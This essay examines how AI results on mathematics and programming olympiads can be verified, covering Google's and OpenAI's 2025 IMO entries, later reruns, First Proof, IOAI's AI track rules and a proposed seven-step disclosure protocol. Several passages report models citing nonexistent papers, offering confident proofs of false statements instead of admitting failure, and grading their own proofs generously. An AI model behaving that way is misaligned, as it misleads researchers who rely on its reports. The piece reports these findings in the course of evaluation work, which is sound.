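Google and OpenAI may have had much stronger models than the public did, or they may have run similar models with more computing power and better selection.

Several facts supported the second explanation in 2025. MathArena's selection step appeared to roughly triple Gemini's score. Huang and Yang's scaffold got five complete proofs from the same Gemini model. Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified this result, but thought it fitted other signs that more test-time compute "gets much of the way to gold". Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind scientist who described the company's entry as "actually very close to the main Gemini model" that people could already use.

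The choice of problems also widened the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 12.3 of the 21 points available on Problems 3, 4 and 5, and MathArena considered the remaining errors in its answers to two of them fairly minor. A model that made slightly fewer mistakes could therefore have gained many points without being able to solve a harder kind of problem.

Google's own later test is the best evidence for the first explanation. Luong and colleagues gave several versions of Gemini 30 hard olympiad problems, and human experts marked the proofs. The scores convert into points as follows:

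| System | 18 new problems (out of 126) | 2025 US olympiad (out of 42) | Altered 2024 IMO problems (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold | 22 | 22 | 8 |
| Public Deep Think | 40 | 22 | 17 |
| Gold-medal Deep Think | 77 | 29 | 32 |

The scaffold added eight points on the six US olympiad problems but only two on the 18 new ones. On the new problems, the gold-medal system scored more than three times as many points as Gemini with the scaffold. If the company's entry had been little more than ordinary Gemini inside a good scaffold, that gap should have been much smaller.

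The figures may favor the gold-medal system because Google designed the test and used it while developing that system. Luong and colleagues also don't report how much computing each version used, so readers can't separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking.

Even so, a public user could not have recreated Google's entry by adding this scaffold to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remark that the entry was "very close" to the main model may have been true of the underlying model, but it would have misled anyone who expected similar proofs from the public one. No comparable test exists for OpenAI's entry, so the evidence that it used a stronger model is less direct.

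### How long others took to reach gold level

Huang and Yang reported their five proofs within days of the companies' announcements, but the problems were already public and no independent grader marked the proofs.

In November 2025, four months after the exam, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a gold-level score on the same IMO paper with a model that anyone could download. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that the company trained one model to find faults in proofs and used a further check to catch reported faults that weren't there. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing its own mistakes before giving an answer. As the proofs got harder to judge, the company used more computing power to label them automatically and trained the fault-finding model on those labels.

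A stronger test came a month later, at the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America. The organisers gave MathArena the problems at the time of the contest and agreed to mark six AI entries. MathArena corrected the formatting but did not change the mathematics. The official graders used the same marking scheme as for students, and knew that the proofs came from AI but not which model had written each one.

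DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, another downloadable model, scored 86% on the Putnam inside the *DeepSeekMath-V2* scaffold. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, that would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The Putnam is a different competition from the IMO, but this entry had new problems and official graders, which a rerun of the 2025 IMO could not have.

| Date of the test | System | Contest | Score | Who graded it | Source |
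|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold | IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | No independent grader | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with the *DeepSeekMath-V2* scaffold | Putnam 2025 | 86% | Official graders | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | US olympiad 2026 | 95% | Three models, with human review | Dekoninck and colleagues |
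| July 2026 | NVIDIA's system | IMO 2026 | 30 of 42 | Official graders | Moshkov and colleagues |

GPT-5.4's result is the most relevant to ordinary users because OpenAI had released the model. It scored about 40 points out of 42 on a new national olympiad, eight months after the experimental systems scored 35 at the IMO. A year earlier, no model released before the US olympiad had scored 5% on it.

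No downloadable system had an officially graded IMO gold until a year after OpenAI's and Google's 2025 entries. Moshkov and colleagues released both of NVIDIA's specially trained models, along with the training data, code and submitted proofs. An outsider with enough processors can therefore repeat NVIDIA's entry, which nobody can do with the 2025 entries from OpenAI and Google.

Most of these tests used different exams, so they don't show exactly when public systems caught up, but they do make the 2025 announcements more credible. Other developers reached a similar level within months, using several different methods, which makes it much less likely that the original scores depended on leaked problems or hidden human help. OpenAI's claim that general training could produce olympiad proofs also looks more plausible now that general models produce them. But these results can't confirm how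 OpenAI trained or ran its 2025 system.

### Reruns of the 2026 IMO

Deedy Das reported perfect scores on the 2026 paper for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and the news covered them widely. To rely on such a test, readers also need the proofs, the name of whoever marked them and the number of times Das retried a failed run. His firm, Menlo Ventures, is an investor in Anthropic, although that gives him no obvious reason to favour OpenAI or Moonshot.

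Cline ran eight models on the same exam and published the records of their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41. Cline also linked to three other groups that got a perfect score from GPT-5.6 Sol with different settings. Das's result for OpenAI is therefore easy to believe. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only 35 in Cline's test, so a perfect score from a Moonshot model needs more support.

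Cline's headline claim was that DeepSeek V4 Flash had won gold for 12 cents. The model scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, and there are several reasons to doubt that score.

Cline ran each model more than once and added up its best score on each problem, whereas a student gets only one try. This can raise the total considerably. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of full marks on each problem and otherwise gets nothing. It would average 21 points in a single run. If it had three tries at each problem and only the best counted, its chance of full marks on each would rise to 87.5% and its average to almost 37 points.

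The 12 cents covers only the model's best run. It excludes the other attempts, including those Cline made while fixing faults in its own software. Someone who pays 12 cents for one run can't count on getting 30 points.

Another problem is that models did all the grading. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each proof without knowing which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. When MathArena tested an earlier set of graders on the 2026 US olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most generous of the three. It gave its own proofs 85.7%, but their final mark after human review was 74.4%. It gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, against 47.0% after review.

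NVIDIA's experience suggests that the 2026 IMO was especially hard for models to grade. NVIDIA's own checking system and a jury of other companies' models both gave its entry about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave too much credit to unfinished proofs.

DeepSeek V4 Flash got five of its 30 points on those two problems. If official graders had given it one point on each, as they did for NVIDIA, its total would have been 27 and it would have missed gold. Two other models in Cline's test also scored 30, so the same doubt applies to them. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is safer because it could lose 13 points and still reach gold level.

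MathArena would have been the natural source for a check with human graders, but by 2026 it had retired its contest tests because the leading models did too well on them and might have seen the problems. Its list of retired contests includes the 2026 US olympiad but not the 2026 IMO.

### Vals AI's test on olympiad programming

Programming contests are easier to rerun because a computer can mark every answer with the official test cases. *IOI* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that compares models, reports such a test on 18 problems from three years of the informatics olympiad, including 2026.

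Each model works inside a general coding program called OpenCode. The model gets the problem statement and the sample files that contestants get. It can write and run its own tests but has no internet access. When it finishes, Vals AI runs the model's final program on the official test cases and awards points for each subtask.

The test is harder than the olympiad in one respect, because the models, unlike contestants, get no scores while they work and have to decide without them when a program is ready. OpenAI's 2024 system would have struggled under this rule, since it often failed to identify its own best programs.

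On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 96.89%, and Claude Opus 5.5 with 95.06%. At 100%, both leaders would have earned all 600 points in 2026, about 100 more than the best human. The listed cost was $5.31 per test for Gemini and $6.50 for Astra.

Those scores are far above the gold-level result that OpenAI announced in August 2025, and they come from models that other people can use. They also exceed the 535 points that NVIDIA's system earned with 50 submissions per problem during the 2026 olympiad. But NVIDIA's system worked on the problems before they became public, while the top models in Vals AI's table took the test afterwards.

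Vals AI says it included three years of problems to check for contamination, and that the companies had trained these models before the 2026 problems came out. If the training dates are right, Gemini's perfect score on the 2026 set is reassuring. For models released in the autumn, though, outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers say about when training ended.

An earlier version of the test gave models a tool that graded their programs as they worked. Vals AI keeps those results on a separate page because they aren't comparable with scores from the newer version. Readers measuring progress should check that both scores come from the same version, even when both tests are named after the same olympiad.

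### Did contest scores predict research ability?

In 2025, success on olympiad problems did not seem to carry over to research mathematics. The public version of Gemini Deep Think reached bronze level on the IMO paper, but it solved only 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with short answers. Epoch AI also asked the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili to try the model on eight challenges from his own research. In six of them, the model cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. Olympiad contestants never have to cite a paper, so an IMO score could not have revealed this weakness.

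Research scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points...* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and that Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. The 88% is from a second version of the test, so it isn't strictly comparable with Deep Think's score.

MathArena found similar progress on questions drawn from new research papers. It estimates that the best model's score on its current tests rose from just under 20% to 80.6% in about a year. In the August 2026 edition of one test, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that settled an open problem.

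A model's olympiad score could be a poor guide to its other abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 74.4% on the 2026 US olympiad, or about 31 points out of 42. In the same month, MathArena asked models to prove statements that sounded plausible but were false. A model could get full credit just by admitting it had no proof. Gemini scored 13.8% because it usually offered a proof anyway.

This matters more in research than in a contest. Olympiad students can safely assume that a statement they are asked to prove is true, but a mathematician with a new conjecture can't, and a convincing false proof may waste weeks. Letting Gemini criticise and revise its answer raised its score only to 34.8%, because it tended to repair the proof instead of checking whether the statement was true.

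Newer models are much less likely to claim to prove false statements. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its 168 answers to the August 2026 edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 answers and reported that it could not find a proof in the other 91.

Rankings also change with the task. GPT-6.1 Sol led MathArena's September short-answer test with 91.5% but completed only 35.8% of the formal proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% on the short answers and 47.2% on the Lean proofs. Someone who used the short-answer ranking to choose between these two models for formal proofs would have picked the weaker one.

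OpenAI provided a much larger test in October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

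The model reportedly made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. That would be a very low score in an olympiad, but it is remarkable for research, where people may work on a problem for years without success. The figure also lets readers see the failures behind the successes, which OpenAI's 2025 contest announcements did not.

The people who saw the 2025 medals as an early sign of research ability were right that it would follow. Kevin Buzzard was also right that a medal alone didn't make a system useful to research mathematicians. Better models arrived between the medals and the later research results, and nobody could have predicted from five olympiad proofs how soon they would come.

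The three withdrawn manuscripts are less than half a per cent of the total, but that count reflects only errors found within a day. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. Research mathematics has no equivalent of an olympiad's team of coordinators, so errors in those papers could take much longer to find.

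## Design an entry that outsiders can verify

At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao listed four weaknesses in the evidence from AI's announced successes in mathematics. As *FrontierMath Erdős* recounts, companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used. Outsiders also can't tell how much people steered the work or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

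A company can't fix most of these weaknesses after a contest, so the safeguards have to be in place before the system sees the problems. For example, a list of entrants compiled after the scores are in may leave out the failures. sragavan99 wanted someone outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions.

### Seven steps, in order

| Step | Doubt it removes | Main cost | What outsiders still have to trust |
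|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the entrant and the number of systems | Whether the company hid other entries that failed | A poor score becomes public | That the company didn't enter more systems under another name |
| 2. Fix the model and scaffold | Whether staff changed the system after seeing the problems | No last-minute improvements | That the fixed system is the one that ran |
| 3. Release the problems to a machine the organisers control | Whether the system had help, a search engine or extra time | Staff time, and access to the developer's system | That nobody leaked the problems, and that nothing outside the machine gave help |
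| 4. Log computing, attempts and human actions | How much effort the score took | Some loss of secrecy | That the log is complete, if the developer kept it |
| 5. Submit once, with a retry rule written beforehand | Whether someone picked the best of several runs | A crash may cost points | That the organisers apply the retry rule evenly |
| 6. Grade without knowing who wrote the answers | Whether the graders favoured an entrant | Expert time | The graders' judgement |
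| 7. Publish every answer and score | Whether the announced result was typical | Embarrassment | That the problems were a fair test |

In a programming contest, submitting once means making one run within the contest's usual submission limit. A proof contest should accept one final answer per problem.

A developer can complete the second step fairly easily, even for a secret model, by using a *cryptographic fingerprint*, also called a hash. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a short string, which has 64 characters in the common SHA-256 version. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and building another file with the same string should be practically impossible. The developer computes fingerprints of the model, the scaffold, the prompts and the settings, and publishes them before the contest, which reveals nothing to the public about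 how the model works. Afterwards, an inspector with permission to see the files repeats the calculation and compares the results.

A company could still publish the fingerprint of one model and run another. To prevent this, the inspector has to compute the fingerprint just before the run, on the machine that will do the work. A company could also publish the fingerprints of 20 systems and later identify only the one that did well, so it has to register the number of systems beforehand.

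A fingerprint can also show that an answer existed by a certain date. In 2025 OpenAI could have posted a fingerprint of its five proofs as soon as it had them, then waited until a week after the closing ceremony to release the proofs and announce its score. The students would have had their week of attention, and anyone could then have confirmed that the proofs hadn't changed since the fingerprint was posted. The fingerprint would not have shown who or what wrote the proofs.

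It also helps if the developer gives the organisers a fingerprint of its log when the session ends. The developer can then hand over the log weeks later, and the organisers can check that it wasn't edited in between. The organisers still can't tell from the fingerprint whether the developer left something out during the run, so a log written by their own machine is better evidence, as is a bill from the computing provider.

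### The rules of the 2026 AI Models Track

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest in which school students build machine-learning programs, wrote unusually detailed rules for AI entrants in 2026. It planned a separate AI track alongside the human contest in Astana, Kazakhstan. The IOAI scheduled two six-hour sessions, on 4 and 6 August, with three tasks in each. Registered organisations would receive the tasks when the students started work.

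Each organisation could enter up to three systems, and at most one of them could use a model that the public can't access. The fee for an extra system was 25,000 euros, whether it used a public or an internal model.

In a company with more than 500 employees, IOAI counts each business unit with its own vice-president as a separate organisation, with its own limit of three systems. It gives the departments of Google DeepMind as an example. Three departments could therefore enter nine systems. If each system had an independent 20% chance of gold, the company would have an 87% chance of at least one gold, compared with 49% if it could enter only three.

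Nobody may withdraw after taking part in a session, which is a clear improvement on contests where a company can keep a poor score private. But entrants see their percentile scores privately and then have 48 hours to choose whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym. Each department would choose for itself, so a company could name its best department and leave the others under pseudonyms. IOAI could fix this by publishing every organisation's name, parent company and number of systems before the first session. Readers would then know how many of a company's entries were missing from the named results.

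The rules do little to commit a company to one system in advance. Each entry needs a distinct identifier, but a company could still change the model behind it between 4 and 6 August. A fingerprint would make such a change detectable.

Entrants run their systems remotely on their own hardware, which can be any size. They may make 50 submissions per task through Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning contests. Kaggle runs every submitted program on the same kind of machine, with one graphics processor. As at AtCoder, this makes the scoring consistent but doesn't limit the computing used to produce the programs. If Google entered, its ownership of Kaggle would also matter, because Kaggle handles the tasks and the scores.

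IOAI has stricter limits on human involvement. It supplies the short prompt that starts the system and another that tells it to continue if it stops. Staff may not correct or improve anything, and the system has to make its own submissions. However, staff may watch the system's output and restart a failed service, so IOAI would need to count the restarts and make sure they don't depend on what the system has written.

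IOAI requires entrants to declare whether they used the internet, search tools, multiple agents, private tools or human-written prompts. It also expects them to publish the time taken, dollar cost and number of tokens used. The main rules don't ban internet access, so a reader would need the declaration to interpret a score.

An entrant that wants a medal must also give the jury confidential records of both sessions. These include the time and content of every model input and output, the tools the system used, and the work of any subordinate agents. The company may take a few weeks to provide them. Someone could edit the records in that time, which is another reason to ask for a fingerprint when each session ends.

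Perhaps the best rule is that IOAI ranks internal models for reference but gives medals only to models that the public can use and whose results the jury can reproduce. Companies can still show what an unreleased system can do, and others can test any result that wins a medal.

The published scores would be much less useful because IOAI releases only each system's percentile, which depends on who else enters. The best of ten weak systems would still come top, and the same system might finish in the middle against stronger rivals a year later. IOAI also keeps the right to make any comparison with the students itself. That should prevent exaggerated headlines, but without raw scores outsiders can't check the comparison or measure progress. They can at least run public models on the tasks, which IOAI promised to release within six weeks.

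Entrants nominate representatives to the track's jury, who can ask questions, hear results and propose decisions. IOAI's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. Entrants have useful technical knowledge, and rivals have a strong motive to look for cheating. But rivals also have a reason to dispute a good score, and they might learn trade secrets from the confidential records. IOAI limits those records to the jurors it assigns to verification, but it does not expressly exclude representatives of other entrants. It would be better to let entrants comment on the rules and keep them out of the verification.

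IOAI planned to issue a final report and awards by about 20 September. No results seem to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear who entered or how well the checks worked. IOAI had reserved the right to clarify the rules before the event. For now, the track is useful as a design but provides no evidence about any system.

### Open systems and hidden problems

An older proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge, was stricter. Developers would have to make their system open source and easy for anyone to reproduce, and release it before the first day of the olympiad. The system would have the same time limit as the students and no internet access, but unlimited computing power. The proof checker Lean would have to be able to check each proof within ten minutes, and an incomplete proof would earn no points.

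Releasing the whole system beforehand is better than publishing a fingerprint, because anyone can run it on the new problems without asking the developer. The formal proofs also remove most of the grading. Outsiders would still need to know how much computing the original run used.

It was hard to find companies willing to enter on these terms. In a discussion on Lean Zulip, a forum for people who use Lean, one participant noted that full openness might not be feasible if the system depended on an organisation's only billion-dollar model. Some systems might also be impossible to package, fingerprint and run on a controlled cloud machine. The fallback under discussion was an honour code, which would have removed much of the proposal's appeal.

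By November 2024 Kevin Buzzard was calling the challenge "basically an inactive idea" on Lean Zulip (2024). He said Daniel Selsam, who had been driving it, had lost interest after becoming convinced that informal proofs were the way forward. When the gold-level results arrived the next July, Eric Wieser wrote on Lean Zulip (2025) that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's conditions. The companies had reached the score the challenge was named for, but had not made their systems public.

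The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize uses prize money to encourage openness. It launched in November 2023 with a $10 million fund and reserves $5 million for the first AI model to reach IMO gold standard in a competition approved by the prize. To collect, the winners must have followed its rules on sharing their work publicly.

The prize's smaller contests also run on Kaggle, but in these the teams submit the model itself. Kaggle runs it on limited hardware, using problems the team hasn't seen. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the winning team in the second contest submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for its score on 50 problems. Staff can't help the model during the run, and Kaggle sets the computing limit. This arrangement covers the second and third steps and most of the fourth.

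It also restricts who can compete. A participant in Lean Zulip's *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) said the largest practical model in the third contest was about the size of gpt-oss-120b, which is far smaller than the leading companies' best models. The answers are whole numbers, so a computer can mark them, but they aren't direct evidence that a model can write a proof.

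A team that gets nightly scores for many versions of its system on the same 50 hidden problems can also end up choosing a version that happens to suit those problems, even if nobody on the team has read them. Kaggle contests usually deal with this by deciding the final ranking on a second hidden set. A company that tunes its system on a private benchmark every night needs a second set too.

### First Proof

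First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that people have solved but not published. It has no human contestants, but its organisers have carried out nearly all of the seven steps, and their experience shows what can go wrong.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted ten problems from their own research, let anyone work on them for a week and then released the solutions. They set no rules about human help and didn't grade the answers.

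OpenAI disclosed in *First Proof submissions* that its staff had arranged exchanges between its model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and that people had chosen the best of a few attempts on some problems. It called the work a "fast sprint" and acknowledged that it was not a properly controlled evaluation. Readers could therefore treat the answers as joint work by a model and people, but they couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

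The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians supplied new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Before the test, each wrote a statement about the proof's novelty and difficulty. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026, and not to discuss the problems with any AI service that might keep them.
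2. The organisers tried several public models on the candidate problems through a service that didn't store the questions. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a search found a source that made it easy.
3. Entrants submitted code that called only public models. The organisers started a fresh cloud machine for each system, gave it all ten problems and allowed 24 hours, with no further human input.
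4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of random animals. Two or three experts reviewed each answer, and an editorial board made the final decision.
5. The organisers published the problems, answers, code, logs, costs and referees' reports on 10 June.

No model in the preliminary tests solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept, so the final set was probably harder for AI than a random selection of research problems. Such a set is useful for finding out what is just beyond current models, but a system's score on it is not an estimate of the share of all research problems the system could solve.

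The cloud machines ran the entrants' scaffolds, while the models ran on their developers' servers. An employee there could have found the requests and intervened. This seems unlikely with a public service that handles a huge number of requests, and Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". The machines could fetch research papers, so the test measured what a system could do with access to the literature.

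To separate small errors from serious ones, the organisers asked each referee whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the flaw without having the correction reviewed. If so, the answer needed only minor revisions and passed. A correct, comprehensible answer could not fail for poor writing or missing citations.

In June, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. First Proof repeated the test in October with new problems.

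| System | Passed in June | Cost in June | Correct in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold | 6, with one answer missing | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model with a single prompt | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | $117 | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) | $36 |
| UCLA's scaffold | 5 | $4,799 | Not tested | |
| Princeton's scaffold | 1 | $1,014 | Not tested | |
| Humanize, using the downloadable model Kimi K3 | Not tested | | 0 | About $2,000 |

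The October results come from First Proof (2026). The published costs let readers see that ProofCouncil's two extra correct answers that month cost about $1,850, and that the open-weight system did not fail for lack of spending.

The missing answer in June is a good argument for a written retry rule. Repeated OpenAI server errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, and the organisers recorded no submission. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered the same problem on a separate retry, and the referees found its answer essentially flawless. ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same model, so it might well have passed too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven". In October First Proof reported that ProofCouncil's score had risen by two to nine, which implies seven in June, but the June decisions show six. A rule giving every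 system one retry after a server failure would have avoided the confusion.

Grading the solutions required experts. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. All three referees noticed. On Problem 5, its argument depended on a misquoted result, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

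Even careful blinding has limits. One referee complained that an answer cited other papers but not "mine", which gave away the referee's identity. The editors also knew which system had written each answer when they combined the reports. In a close case, it would be safer for them to learn the system's name only after reaching a verdict.

The October round added negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing on several problems. The IMO gives no credit for leaving a problem blank, so an AI track that adopted this scoring could measure how well systems recognize when they can't solve a problem, which the students' marks don't measure.

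### Why independence covers money and access

Even a test run perfectly by someone outside the company can leave doubts, as the dispute over Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems showed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on them. Many outsiders, including some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. An agreement with OpenAI had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement.

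Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But readers of the score had assumed that OpenAI couldn't have seen the problems, and they now had to rely on an unwritten promise. Even without training on the problems, a developer that can read them can learn which skills the test measures.

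Funding a test and seeing its problems early are separate risks, since a company could do either without the other. First Proof accepts money from AI companies, including unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in October it tested systems from both. It discloses the donations and doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. It also keeps the problems from the companies until the test begins. A donor might still hope for goodwill, but it can't suppress a bad score.

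An organiser can deal with much of this by publishing a one-page disclosure before the test. It should list who paid, who has seen the problems or solutions, who chose the graders, who can delay or block publication, and who worked on both the contest and an entrant's system.

### What developers object to

Secrecy is the most serious objection. A company may not want to reveal an unreleased model's design, cost or even existence, and it can't easily hand a huge model to an olympiad committee. But refusing to test such models leaves gaps in the results. Husain (2026) reported in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part in First Proof's June round because the organisers couldn't independently rule out human help. The round was therefore a more reliable test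 of public systems, but it produced no results for some of the strongest systems overall.

A third-party evaluator bound by confidentiality could close part of that gap. The evaluator would bring the problems to the company's offices or data centre, check the fingerprints, start the run and watch it. It could examine the full logs there without taking a copy. The public would get the score, the answers, a range for the amount of computing used and a list of any departures from the rules.

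The evaluator's contract matters as much as the visit. It can protect the model's design, but it should let the evaluator publish any result and disclose who paid. The FrontierMath agreement kept the funding relationship confidential, which was the fact readers most needed. The evaluator should also have no stake in a rival, since a company will reasonably refuse to show its logs to a competitor.

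Remote access is easier to arrange but provides weaker verification. A company could give the evaluator a private connection to its model, but the evaluator couldn't see whether a person or a different model was helping. If the model is public, the evaluator can use the same service as everyone else, which makes it harder for the company to give the entry special treatment.

Cost is a weaker objection. In First Proof's June round, the cloud machines cost less than $35 in total, and the AI models used by all four systems cost about $9,100 altogether. The experts' time was worth much more. If all 30 referees worked through both days of the grading meeting, they spent 60 person-days on 39 answers, or about one and a half per answer. Olympiad proofs are shorter and the official graders already know the problems, so marking the proofs should take much less time. Programming contests need hardly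 any extra marking.

Organisers have a stronger case when they complain about workload. The IOI's committee relies on volunteers, who have to fit any AI contest around hotels, visas, buses and the students' tasks. The IOI's scientific committee reported in IOI minutes that 9 of the 57 tasks proposed for 2026 were low-quality and AI-generated, so AI was already creating extra work before any system had entered.

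Marking the AI answers need not add much work. The 666 students at the 2026 IMO could hand in up to 3,996 answers. If ten companies each entered two systems, they would add up to 120, or about 3%. Supervising ten companies in different data centres would be much harder. The organisers could leave that to an outside evaluator, charge every AI entrant the same fee to cover it, and have the AI answers marked after the students' results are final.

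Without waiting for any of this, a developer can announce how many systems it will run, publish fingerprints before the exam, and promise to release every answer by a fixed date. These steps take almost no effort and need no help from the organisers. They would make it much harder to hide a failure or change the system halfway through, though the entry would still be unsupervised.

### A one-page disclosure form

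The form below covers Xiaohongshu's entry at the 2026 IMO, based on the public reports. "Blank" means those reports don't settle the point. The last column matters because a company can fill in every line and still be the only source for most of them.

| Item | Public answer | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | IMO, 15 and 16 July 2026 | Organisers |
| Systems registered beforehand | Blank | |
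| Model and scaffold | A separately developed branch of dots3-note, in a scaffold built for the company's own use | Press reports |
| Fingerprint published before the exam | Blank | |
| Who ran it | Xiaohongshu | The company |
| Who watched it run | Blank | |
| When the problems arrived and the answers left | After the students had finished each day, with a deadline of a few hours; exact times blank | Press reports |
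| Software | Python; no Lean | Press reports |
| Internet access | Blank | |
| Human actions | Staff only kept the system running; number of restarts blank | The company and press reports |
| Computing and cost | Blank | |
| Attempts per problem | The system checked and revised its proofs, sometimes over several rounds; number blank | Press reports |
| Complete runs on this paper, including abandoned ones | Blank | |
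| End of training and preparation for the contest | Blank | |
| Graders | The IMO's organisers | The company |
| Score | 42 out of 42 | The company; confirmation from the IMO blank |
| Answers published in full | Blank; former medallists have discussed the answer to Problem 3 | Press reports |
| Payments to the organisers | Blank | |
| Early access to the problems by anyone who helped prepare the system | Blank | |
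| Can the public use the same system? | No; the model released on 14 August is a different version | Press reports |
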